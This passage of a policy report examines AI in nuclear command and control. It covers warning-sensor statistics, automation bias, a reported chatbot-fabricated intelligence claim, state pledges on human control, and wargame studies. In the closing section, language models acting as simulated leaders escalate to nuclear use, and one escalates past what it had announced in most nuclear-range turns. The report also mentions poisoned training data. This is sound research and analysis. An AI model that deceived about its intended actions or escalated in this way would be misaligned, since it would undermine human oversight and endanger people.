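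Public accounts disagree about how much AI is already in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. But the Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* says that simpler forms of AI already work in areas such as early-warning sensors. Experts at a February 2026 roundtable also took it as given that parts of NC3 contain AI, according to the Federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Much of this disagreement is probably about what counts as AI, since warning systems have relied on automatic processing for decades.

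The table draws on the Federation's two publications and on Agahi.

| Use | Public evidence | How it could help | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor processing | Simple AI in use. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks | Fewer false alarms | Misreads an event unlike its training data |
| Intelligence analysis | In use in conventional war. A Pentagon innovation unit plans a tool to combine satellite, radar and other data on threats | Finds connections that analysts miss | Invents facts or relies on old ones |
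| War plans and advice to leaders | Proposed | More options, updated faster | Omits good options or presents bad ones attractively |
| Communications | Proposed | Reroutes messages around damage | Spreads an error quickly |
| Network defence | Proposed, as a search for software flaws | Finds flaws before an enemy does | Adds new software that an enemy could attack |
| Warhead research | In use for simulating how weapons age | Finds problems without a nuclear test | Leaks secret data |

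The roundtable's experts thought AI might carry less risk in research than in decision support, where the risk could be extreme. They also warned of "function creep", in which a tool approved for a minor task is gradually used for a more sensitive one.

### Recognising a launch and recognising an attack

Northrop Grumman's software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to classify it as a missile or not. Other proposed tools would compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier ones, or check the data for odd patterns that suggest a broken sensor. These tools could all have helped with past false alarms, several of which came from sunlight, the moon or faulty equipment.

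Faster processing could also give leaders more time to decide. In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers conferred for about five or six minutes. If AI let them finish in two, a leader facing a land-based missile would have about 13 minutes after radar detection instead of 9 or 10. For a submarine-launched missile, the maximum would rise from two minutes to five. But the officers used their time to discover that the sensor data did not match what their screens showed, so a shorter conference helps only if the AI compares them at least as well. One panellist at the Federation's roundtable argued that delay is also valuable because it leaves time for diplomacy.

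The lack of data from real nuclear attacks matters less for detecting a launch than for recognising an attack. A program can learn to detect launches from the many examples of test missiles, space rockets and false alarms. Engineers have no examples of a nuclear missile attack, so they have to simulate one, and a simulation contains only what its designers expected an enemy to do. Agahi makes a similar distinction between detecting a launch and judging whether it is a threat, which requires political and military context. Better software might have dismissed the sunlit clouds that misled the Soviet satellites in 1983. It would have identified the Norwegian rocket of 1995 as a rocket, but someone would still have had to work out why it had been launched.

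Even a large improvement in accuracy does not make a single alarm trustworthy. The sensor in the earlier example detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm 1% of the time. Suppose AI cuts the false alarm rate to 0.1% without missing any more attacks.

| Evidence | Probability of attack, quiet day | Probability of attack, crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm, original sensor | 0.01% | 9% |
| One alarm, AI with a tenth of the false alarms | 0.1% | 50% |
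| Two alarms, original sensors with independent errors | 1% | 91% |

In this example, a second independent sensor is worth much more than a tenfold improvement in the first. An AI that merges satellite and radar data into one assessment could therefore make warning worse, even while improving each sensor, if officers relied on that assessment instead of looking at the two sources separately.

### Deception

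Accuracy in tests is also weak evidence of accuracy against an enemy who is trying to mislead the system. Unlike clouds, an enemy can adapt to the software that watches it. Shanahan warns that states could use fabricated audio, video or text to distort the judgement of political and military leaders, or to corrupt the indicators that analysts watch for signs of war. The Federation's memo adds that an enemy might tamper with a model's training data, and that large models are so opaque that the damage could go unnoticed.

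Deception can also make people reject true information. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference in August 2026 that simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information (Defense One, 2026). In a nuclear crisis, a leader who expects forgeries might wisely ignore a fake order to mobilise, but might also dismiss a genuine message from the other side offering to stop.

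### The Chinese ship

Language models add a different problem, often called hallucination or confabulation. They can produce false statements that sound as confident as true ones. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a possible example. In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an analyst at a special operations command wrote an intelligence report with the help of a chatbot, which misidentified the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft were already flying and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials examined the report more closely. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war".

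The story rests on anonymous sources. Two weeks later no other major outlet had verified it, according to a Guardian article by the AI critics Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, quoted in Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026). The claim about a war is also one person's opinion. Boarding a Chinese ship would have been a serious provocation, but a war would have taken several more decisions, and a nuclear war more still.

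If the account is right, though, it fits one of Shanahan's main warnings, that AI outside the nuclear command system could influence decisions inside it without the decision-makers knowing. He also called language models too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Models have improved a great deal since he wrote that in 2025. Better models should produce fewer fabricated facts, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot because they will appear among many correct statements.

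Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, points out that even before AI, bad analysts failed to tell their colleagues how uncertain their information was or where it came from. She says in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) that AI makes it much easier to feel confident in an assessment while knowing less about its origins.

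### How small errors add up

The American nuclear command system has over 200 components, according to the Federation's memo, and many other military networks feed into it. If AI runs in many of them, one system's output becomes another's input. If a piece of information passes through ten programs that each handle it correctly 99% of the time, the chance that it comes through intact is about 90%. With thirty programs, the chance is about 74%.

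These figures exaggerate the danger from random mistakes, because real systems have backups and most errors would be harmless or obvious. But they don't account for how uncertainty tends to get lost as one program passes its results to the next. One program might rate an object as 60% likely to be a missile launcher. If the next program records only that there is a launcher, a third may count it as part of a mobilisation, and a fourth may summarise the mobilisation for a general. The general then reads a firm statement that began as little better than a guess, even though no program malfunctioned.

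Old data can cause the same damage. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, an American strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating writes that outdated data was the likely cause, and that the role of Maven, the Pentagon's AI-based command system, remains unclear. Palantir, which makes Maven, later changed it to recheck the underlying intelligence before making recommendations.

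### Automation bias

People are supposed to catch such errors before anyone acts on them. Automation bias makes that less likely, because it can lead people to follow a wrong instruction from the machine or to overlook a problem the machine did not flag.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in a military scenario in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then let them change their answers after advice from a human analyst or an AI. Those who knew least about AI were slightly reluctant to follow its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this effect levelled off among people with more knowledge and experience. A short training course might therefore make officers worse at checking an AI, by giving them confidence in it before they understand how it fails. But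 the participants were members of the public, and their mistakes put no one in danger.

Older aviation experiments give a better idea of the effect's size. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments during a simulated flight. All the students had gauges that were always accurate, and some also had help from a computer that was usually right.

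| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| No computer aid | Students responded correctly to about 97% of events |
| The aid failed to mention an event | Students with the aid responded to about 59% |
| The aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted | Students followed it about 65% of the time |

Many of the students missed the computer's mistakes because they had stopped looking at the gauges, which showed the correct information.

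Professionals can make the same mistake. In a 1998 study, Mosier and colleagues put airline pilots in a simulator and gave them a false warning of an engine fire, with no other sign of one. All the pilots who received the warning shut down the engine, and many later remembered other signs of fire that had not been there. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference, but pilots who already felt personally accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. These results give some support for keeping people like Major Hering, who expected to answer for what he did, but also suggest that a regulation cannot easily create that attitude.

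Evidence from war is less controlled. Keating cites reporting by +972 Magazine that Israeli personnel in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for targets chosen by an AI system called Lavender, even though it was wrong up to 10% of the time. Those personnel were approving targets throughout a long campaign. A nuclear warning officer would see far fewer alarms and know that far more depended on each one, which might make them more careful. But they would also have only a few minutes, and most research on automation bias suggests that people rely on machines more when short of time.

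Better AI can weaken the human check, because an officer who comes to trust the AI may catch fewer of its errors. In an invented example, an AI makes 1,000 assessments a year and gets ten wrong. A wary officer catches nine of those errors, so one gets through. An improved model gets only one assessment wrong, but the officer has come to trust it and now catches only one error in five. The expected number of errors that get through each year falls from 1 to 0.8, a reduction of only 20%, even though the AI makes a tenth as many errors. Testers would miss this effect if they evaluated the model without the officer.

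In the Federation's memo, this process ends with a person who is officially "in the loop" and must approve each decision, but in practice only watches the AI make them. *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, a September 2026 article by Isabelle Williams for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, considers a promise of human control insufficient. Williams writes that it is unclear what meaningful control would be if leaders depend on AI assessments, or have so little time that they need AI to keep up. Petrov could doubt his computer because he knew the satellites' weaknesses and could ask other people what they saw. An officer whose sources had all passed through the same AI could not get an independent account from other people.

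### Numbing, speed and overload

Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current AI could contribute to a nuclear war without making a mistake or recommending a strike, by worsening existing weaknesses in human judgement. One of these is psychic numbing, in which people's feelings do not keep pace with the number of victims.

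In one experiment, nearly 3,000 American adults read about a winnable ground war with Iran. In the scenario, a nuclear strike on a city would end the war sooner and prevent any more American troop deaths. Each participant first saw one of two versions of the strike, and later saw both side by side.

| Choice offered | Support for nuclear use |
|---|---|
| Ground war, or a strike killing 100,000 civilians | 31.6% |
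| Ground war, or a strike killing 2 million civilians | 27.6% |
| Ground war, or either strike | 40%, of which 5.1 points for the deadlier strike |

When people saw only one strike, support was just four points lower if it killed 2 million people rather than 100,000. Seeing both strikes made participants reject the deadlier one, but it also made the smaller one more popular. Anyone willing to kill 2 million people should also be willing to kill 100,000 for the same result, so adding the deadlier option should not have raised total support much above 31.6%. Total support rose to 40%, apparently because 100,000 deaths looked moderate by comparison.

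No AI took part in the experiment, and a president with advisers might react differently from a member of the public answering a survey. Human planners already choose which strikes a president sees. The result still matters for an AI that drafts options, because its list could push a leader towards nuclear use even if every casualty estimate were accurate, and a check for factual errors would not catch the problem.

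Slovic and Lin (2020) argued that fast, intuitive reactions may be the worst way to decide about nuclear weapons. Their newer article adds that AI can deliver warnings, images and interpretations faster than people can take them in. In one of their examples, an AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official takes this as possible preparation for an attack, though the enemy might have moved the launchers to protect them. If the official's side then raises its alert level, the enemy's AI may detect that just as quickly, and each government will have accurate evidence that the other is getting ready for war.

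This part of the argument is more speculative than the survey. AI could also reduce overload by filtering and summarising, which is one of the main reasons to use it. That depends partly on whether officials use its output in place of reports they already receive or in addition to them.

### The case for AI advisers

Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, argues in *AI in the nuclear fight?* (2026) that AI could help officials understand how a conflict might escalate, but that responsible governments cannot let a computer decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, have also suggested that AI could improve thinking about escalation.

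This is most convincing for work done before a crisis. Planners could ask a model how an enemy might interpret a particular deployment, have it argue against their assumptions, or run hundreds of variations of a war game. If it invented a fact, they would have weeks to notice. They could also discard most of its suggestions and still benefit from one that nobody had considered. The model wouldn't need to be as reliable as a warning system for any of this. The danger is that leaders who find it helpful in planning will want to consult it during a crisis, when they have no time to check its answers.

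Singer makes a broader objection in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. He expects that AI will not start a nuclear war any time soon and sees leaders as the main danger. The launch procedures described earlier give his view considerable support. An American president can order an unprovoked strike without consulting a computer or anyone else, and removing all AI from the command system would not change that.

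But the risks from a leader's judgement and an AI's advice are connected. Slovic and Lin also think that human fallibility would cause the war, and they worry about AI because it gives information to fallible people. A president's caution may matter more for safety than the quality of the advice. Singer's argument is a good reason to reform sole authority as well as AI, but it doesn't justify neglecting what the president is told.

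### Fail-safe reviews and testing

Williams wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. These are comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of whether nuclear weapons and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former US ambassador to the United Nations, led one for the United States in the early 1990s.

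AI makes such a review harder. Williams writes that earlier reviewers could assume systems behaved largely as designed, human judgement remained central, and engineers could test the technology adequately. Reviewers may now have to question all three assumptions. They would also have to look beyond the nuclear forces, since the chatbot in the story of the Chinese ship was not part of them. They would need to repeat the review often, because a supplier can replace a model several times in the years a traditional review might take.

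The Federation's memo proposes three tests that would fill in some of the detail. Testers would measure how often a model invents information when it works with realistic, probably classified, data, and specialists would attack the system to find its weaknesses. Testers would also observe operators using it while tired, distracted or under pressure. Only this last test could detect automation bias. Shanahan's proposal would take less work. He wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. A similar rule for ordinary intelligence might have prompted someone to check the report on the ship's cargo much earlier.

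### A numerical ceiling

Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan, in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024), suggest borrowing from the regulation of nuclear power plants, where designers must show that the probability of a serious accident stays below a set limit. States would set a similar limit on the probability of an accidental launch, and an AI system would have to meet it whether or not a person was formally in the loop.

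The United States already sets limits of this kind for the weapons themselves. Since 1968 its standards have required that the chance of a warhead detonating through a fault in normal conditions be no more than one in a billion over its lifetime. Engineers can support that figure by testing switches and explosives thousands of times, but nobody can test a launch decision that way. To be 95% confident from experience alone that accidental launches happen less than once in 10 million years would take about 30 million years without one.

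Officials would therefore have to estimate the probability from its parts. Suppose there are three serious false alarms a year, roughly the American rate in 1979 and 1980, and an AI reports one in 1,000 of them as a real attack. The table shows how the probability depends on the people who check the AI's report.

| How people respond when the AI endorses a false alarm | Chance of a mistaken launch each year |
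|---|---|
| Officers accept 1 in 100, and the leader then launches in 1 in 100 | 1 in 3.3 million |
| Officers accept half, and the leader then launches in 1 in 100 | 1 in 67,000 |
| Officers accept half, and the leader then launches in half | 1 in 1,300 |

The AI is equally accurate in every row, so the answer changes by a factor of 2,500 because of how far people think for themselves, which is the quantity officials know least about. A government could appear to meet almost any ceiling by choosing an optimistic figure for that independence. The exercise would still be useful if the government had to publish the figure, or at least defend it before independent reviewers, who could compare it with experiments such as Skitka's.

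### Evidence that bypasses the AI

A more direct remedy is to require officers to confirm an AI's warning of an attack with evidence that the AI has not processed. This would extend the two-sensor rule to software. If the AI processed the satellite data, for example, officers would need confirmation from radar data that had not passed through it. A second AI would offer less protection because the two might make the same mistakes, particularly if they were trained on similar data.

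Strategic Air Command introduced a similar check after the faulty-chip alarms of 1980, when it told its duty officer to compare NORAD's warnings with the sensors' own data. The same check would work with AI as long as officers practised reading the unprocessed data regularly enough to keep the skill. Checking would take time in a crisis, and a state that relied on launching before the first warheads landed might not accept the delay, though a state with submarines that could survive an attack could tolerate it.

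The rule is harder to apply to intelligence, because governments use AI there when they have more material than people can read. Analysts could not check every document, but they could trace the few claims that would justify military action back to an original photograph, intercept or witness. The officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship apparently did something like this after the aircraft had taken off.

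## What states have promised about human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly promised that humans will stay in control of nuclear weapons. Israel and North Korea have not. Some of the promises cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while others also cover the steps that inform the decision or carry it out. They are more general than, for example, a rule requiring officers to check an AI against sensor data it has not processed.

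The difference matters because AI is entering those surrounding steps first. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command called AI and machine learning "now integral" to the command's mission of interpreting large streams of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026).

### How the pledges came about

In January 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that nuclear states affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, who worked for the commission and then at the White House, told ChinaTalk that he proposed such a pledge in mid-2021 and that officials at the Pentagon found the idea odd. He thinks the pledge got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's main statement of nuclear policy, almost because officials there had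 bigger problems.

McGuire rejects "no AI in NC3", the popular summary of the pledge. He wants AI throughout the warning and detection systems, with only the decision to use nuclear weapons reserved for the president. But the review also requires a human in the steps that inform the president.

In May 2024 Paul Dean, a US State Department official, urged China and Russia to match the American, British and French commitments, The News International reported. Presidents Biden and Xi issued a shorter version of the commitment that November. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House, said it had taken a couple of years to obtain. Both governments published the same sentence, though Vaddi would not call it an agreement.

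### Which pledges would cover an AI that filters warnings

Suppose sensors detect 100 heat sources. An AI discards 97 as clouds, fires and sunlight, and writes a short assessment of the other three. Officers see the assessment, as does the president in an emergency. The table shows which pledges would apply to the AI. Their wording comes from the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, and the last column is an interpretation of it.

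| Date | Source | Wording | Does it cover the AI filter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | British defence AI strategy | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times | Probably not |
| August 2022 | US, British and French paper | Human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on use | Yes, if filtering is "critical" |
| October 2022 | US posture review | A human "in the loop" for the same actions | Yes, if filtering is "critical" |
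| September 2024 | Summit blueprint on military AI, endorsed by the US, Britain, France and Pakistan | Nearly the same as August 2022 | Yes, if filtering is "critical" |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| December 2024 | Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025 | AI should not compromise "positive human actions in execution" of the president's decisions | No, as this covers only execution |
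| November 2025 | Chinese white paper | Humans take "ultimate responsibility", with "all relevant weapons systems" under human control | Probably not, as a filter is not a weapon |
| February 2026 | Indian foreign secretary | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Probably not |
| 2026 | US report to the nuclear treaty conference | A human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" | Yes |
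| 2026 | Russian report to the same conference | Human judgement plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |

In its own statement to the UN, Pakistan supported human control over "employment decisions", but the blueprint it signed also covers the steps that inform those decisions. On paper, Pakistan has therefore accepted a wider commitment than China or India.

The American wording changed slightly in 2026. The 2022 version required a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing the president, which suggests a human at every important step. The new version drops that phrase. The drafters may only have wanted a shorter sentence, but a government could now claim that one human somewhere in the process is enough.

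Even the widest wording does not define what the human must do. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of "in the loop" requires a person to select and authorise specific targets, but it was meant for weapons and is hard to apply to a filter, which has no targets. An officer could satisfy the pledge by reviewing all 100 heat sources, which would defeat the purpose of the filter, or by reading the AI's assessment and forwarding it. An officer who only read the assessment would never see the 97 discarded signals, and automation bias might lead them to accept the AI's assessment of the other three.

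The pledges also differ on what they allow after a president's decision. Vaddi imagines a president approving a single strike option, after which autonomous systems already in the region find and hit the targets. Because a human made the decision, this would satisfy a pledge about the decision, but arguably not a pledge about carrying it out. Vaddi said the United States has no such nuclear delivery systems. McGuire cited American concern about Poseidon, Russia's uncrewed nuclear-powered underwater vehicle, and said he would support a clear ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future.

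The reasons behind a pledge affect how long it will probably last. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, quote the commander of Russia's missile forces as calling it "currently impractical" to replace a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons, because nobody had yet fully studied the technology. A government that keeps humans in charge only for that reason could change its mind as AI improves.

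### The UN resolution of December 2025

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. This would cover the warning filter whether or not filtering counts as "critical". The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), also urged nuclear states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It is not legally binding. Mexico, which proposed it, stressed that it created no new mechanism and would cost nothing.

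The United Nations vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. Six nuclear-armed states voted against: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic also voted against. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained.

In their *Explanation of vote* (2025), France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, and they repeated their own 2022 pledge. Australia also wanted more about the benefits but voted in favour, while Japan abstained for a similar reason. The resolution does mention one benefit, that AI could help verify disarmament, so their objection seems a weak reason for the three governments to reject a principle they already accept. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance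 of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, suggest that nuclear states wanted to avoid the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create. The resolution's demand also covers whole systems, which is more than any of the three had promised.

Russia called the resolution premature. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate said that states had no shared definition of AI or human control, so any commitment would be open to many interpretations. He wanted the discussion to take place mainly among nuclear-armed states, as part of wider talks on strategic stability. His point about definitions is good, as the warning filter shows, but it is a reason to start defining the terms. The nuclear-armed states have not held sustained talks of their own to do so.

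Pakistan complained that the resolution ignored risks outside command systems, as well as differences in how nuclear states run those systems and what they disclose about them. Switzerland voted for it but thought it neglected what is specific to human control of nuclear weapons, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). At the same meeting, Egypt regretted that Mexico had weakened the draft to win over nuclear states, which rejected it or abstained anyway.

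Some countries without nuclear weapons worry that promising human control makes a human decision to use them seem acceptable. Zimbabwe (2025) said that its vote in favour did not license any use of nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues report that similar objections kept a sentence on human control out of the US-led 2023 political declaration on military AI.

### What followed in 2026

UN members held their first meeting on military AI under UN auspices in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes it as an informal exchange. The meeting arose from a resolution on military AI in general, separate from the nuclear resolution. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States supported an earlier version of the general resolution in 2024 but voted against it in 2025, warning of "a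 global governance regime". The follow-up to the nuclear resolution was a place on the agenda of the General Assembly session that opened in September 2026.

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also held a review conference in 2026. The treaty recognises five states as having nuclear arsenals, and its other members agree not to acquire any. The United States and Russia wrote their reports in the table for this conference, and France cited the August 2022 pledge in its report. The conference did not settle what human control means. In July the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations, and no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put the principle of human control into practice.

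In September 2026 Daryl Kimball wrote in Arms Control Today that nuclear states had still not held sustained discussions on how each would apply and enforce human control. That includes the United States and China, whose presidents made a joint statement in 2024.

### American bills on autonomous launch

In 2023, US Senator Edward Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck tried to write the principle into law. Their Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act would have prohibited using federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapons system. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

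By then Congress had passed section 1638, which is law but weaker than the bill. It states a policy that AI "should not" compromise the principle of human action, whereas the bill would have banned spending. Officials would have found a spending ban harder to ignore, because Congress controls spending and can audit it. Neither text would have restricted the warning filter much, since the bill covered launching weapons and the policy on human action covers carrying out the president's decision.

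Section 1638's one advantage over the posture review is that a new administration can't change the law without Congress.

### Why nobody can check a pledge

Under New START, American and Russian inspectors could visit bases and count warheads on missiles. Human control is much harder to inspect because it depends on software and on how people behave. The same computers could run with or without a human approval step, and a technician could remove the step after the inspectors left. Inspectors would also need to learn how the command system worked, which no government wants a rival to know.

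Seeing a person at the console would not prove that a human was in control either. Inspectors could confirm that an officer had to approve each warning, but they could not tell whether the officer would ever reject one, and even the officer's commanders might not know.

Mennesson and Harjani note that nuclear states have consistently been reluctant to disclose details of their command systems. It has been unclear for decades how automatic Russia's Perimeter system is. Moscow's statement that human judgement plays a decisive role may be true, but no other government can verify it.

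An unverified pledge can still have some value. A government whose submarines would survive a first strike has little reason to cheat, and officers and engineers can cite the pledge when they object to a design. Unverified pledges are least reassuring from a state that fears losing its leaders or its weapons in the first minutes of a war. North Korea, which seems to have that fear, has made no pledge.

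### Making human control specific

Most proposals start by replacing the general principle with a list of tasks. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear states identify which features of AI they find destabilising, then work out how the risks would appear in each part of the command system. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine shows what such a list might contain. Its conditions for nuclear use involve receiving data on a missile launch, judging whether a conventional attack poses a critical threat, and assessing damage to important state or military sites. A pledge could specify who must make each judgement and what an AI may contribute.

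The long debate over autonomous conventional weapons is another starting point. A 2024 UN report listed what states thought human operators of these weapons must be able to do, and Su and colleagues think some of the principles could apply to nuclear forces. The table applies them to the AI that filters warnings.

| What operators of autonomous weapons need | A possible equivalent for the warning filter |
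|---|---|
| Enough information about the system and the situation | Officers know its error rates and can see the signals it discarded |
| Limits on its tasks, targets, duration and area of use | It may sort heat signals but may not estimate an enemy's intentions |
| The ability to change its objectives | Officers can make it discard fewer signals |
| The ability to interrupt it or switch it off | Officers can work without it, and regularly practise doing so |

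A government could test each of these rules in an exercise, for example by switching off the filter without notice and timing the officers' response. It could also publish the rules without revealing how the filter works. Other countries could not confirm the exercise results, but they would know what the government had promised.

Kimball proposes a coordinated or, ideally, binding commitment to human control, along with technical talks on automated "firebreaks" to stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. A firebreak could work even if a tired officer missed a problem, but it would have to block the AI without blocking a valid presidential order, and outsiders would find it as hard to inspect as any other software in the system.

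The European Leadership Network, a security think tank, recommends halting the use of the riskiest AI models until states agree on a framework for assessing them. For less risky models, it recommends official bilateral talks on human control while outside experts discuss practical oversight methods. The halt would be the stronger measure, but states would first have to agree on which models were too risky, and would then face the same verification problem.

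Su and colleagues also suggest regulating behaviour the other side can observe. They cite two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, one from 1972 on preventing incidents at sea and one from 1989 on dangerous military activities. A modern equivalent might set rules for how AI-enabled drones behave near another country's nuclear forces. Each side could see whether the other's drones kept their distance and would not need to inspect any software, but it could not see whether an AI had filtered the warning on the other side's screens.

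## How AI models behave when they are given the decision

Nuclear-armed states have promised to let only humans make launch decisions, but researchers can give the decision to an AI in a simulation and record what it chooses. Although simulations cannot show what a model would do with real missiles, they are the most direct evidence of how language models treat nuclear threats, nuclear use and the risk of retaliation.

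### The experiments of 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run the governments of invented countries. The models could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks, invade or use nuclear weapons. They tended to escalate even when the scenario began without a conflict, and occasionally chose to use nuclear weapons.

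Max Lamparth, a member of that team, also led *Human vs. Machine* (2024), which compared models with national security experts in a wargame about a US-China crisis that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario shifted their choices considerably. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

### Payne's crisis games

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) simulated 21 crises between two fictional nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. The games lasted 329 turns in total.

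Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from a ladder of 30 options, which ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave every option a score between -95 and 1,000, but the models saw only written descriptions. Before acting, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move and announced what it intended to do, though it could then act differently. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low. In the range from a nuclear demonstration to a limited nuclear strike, however, it escalated further than it had announced 70% of the time, and its opponents did not learn to expect this.

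The table shows the percentage of each model's 14 appearances in which it reached each level at least once. A game between a model and itself counts as two appearances.

| Highest level reached was at least | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as an alert | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to destroy cities | 64% | 29% | 36% |
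| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Payne reports that both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games (20 of 21), and that at least one side reached the level of tactical use in the same share of games. The 95% is a share of games, not of decisions. Press coverage reduced these results to that one number. AI Frontiers writes that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time", and quotes a New York Post headline that called them more willing than humans to start a nuclear war.

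Nuclear strikes were a small share of the models' choices in those games. An appendix counts only 28 choices at or above the level of tactical nuclear use that were followed by another turn. Even if both players had made another on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 out of roughly 650 choices, or about 11%. Some of these were threats, because a threat to destroy cities ranks higher on the ladder than a tactical strike, so a game could count as nuclear use even if nobody had fired a nuclear weapon. No humans played the games, although the headline compares the models with humans.

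### Deadlines

Nine games had no deadline and could run for up to 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in them.

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the level of tactical use | 1 of 6 appearances | 8 of 8 |
| Median of its highest level | 175 (moving tactical weapons forward) | 900 (between a threat to cities and a final warning) |
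| Wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

In one game, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn of a contest for mineral deposits. It wrote that nuclear use could invite retaliation but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat", then used a tactical nuclear weapon and won. Its opponents had come to expect restraint from it. Against other models, Claude won all six of its games without a deadline and two of its six games with one.

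The deadline may not have caused all of this, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios from the games without them. In one scenario, players read that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. In another, they read that the regime faced destruction and that all options had to be considered. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effects of the deadline and the scenario. Separating them would require running the same crisis with and without a deadline.

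The finding is still relevant to launch authority because a leader who wants to fire before enemy warheads land has only minutes to act. Testers who saw GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended games would have called it cautious, perhaps too cautious.

### No concessions

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender. No model chose one in roughly 650 decisions, even when it was losing badly. The most conciliatory choice any model made was to return forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may have left the models able to escalate but not to give in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

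A simpler explanation is that the rules rewarded escalation. On each turn the side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. According to the briefings, a player that backed down would lose its allies, its standing or its regime. A human given those instructions might not have conceded either. But the Cuban missile crisis ended because both sides gave something up, and an AI that had learned from such rules that concessions never help would be badly prepared for a real crisis.

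### Accidents

Payne also built accidents into the game. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew about it.

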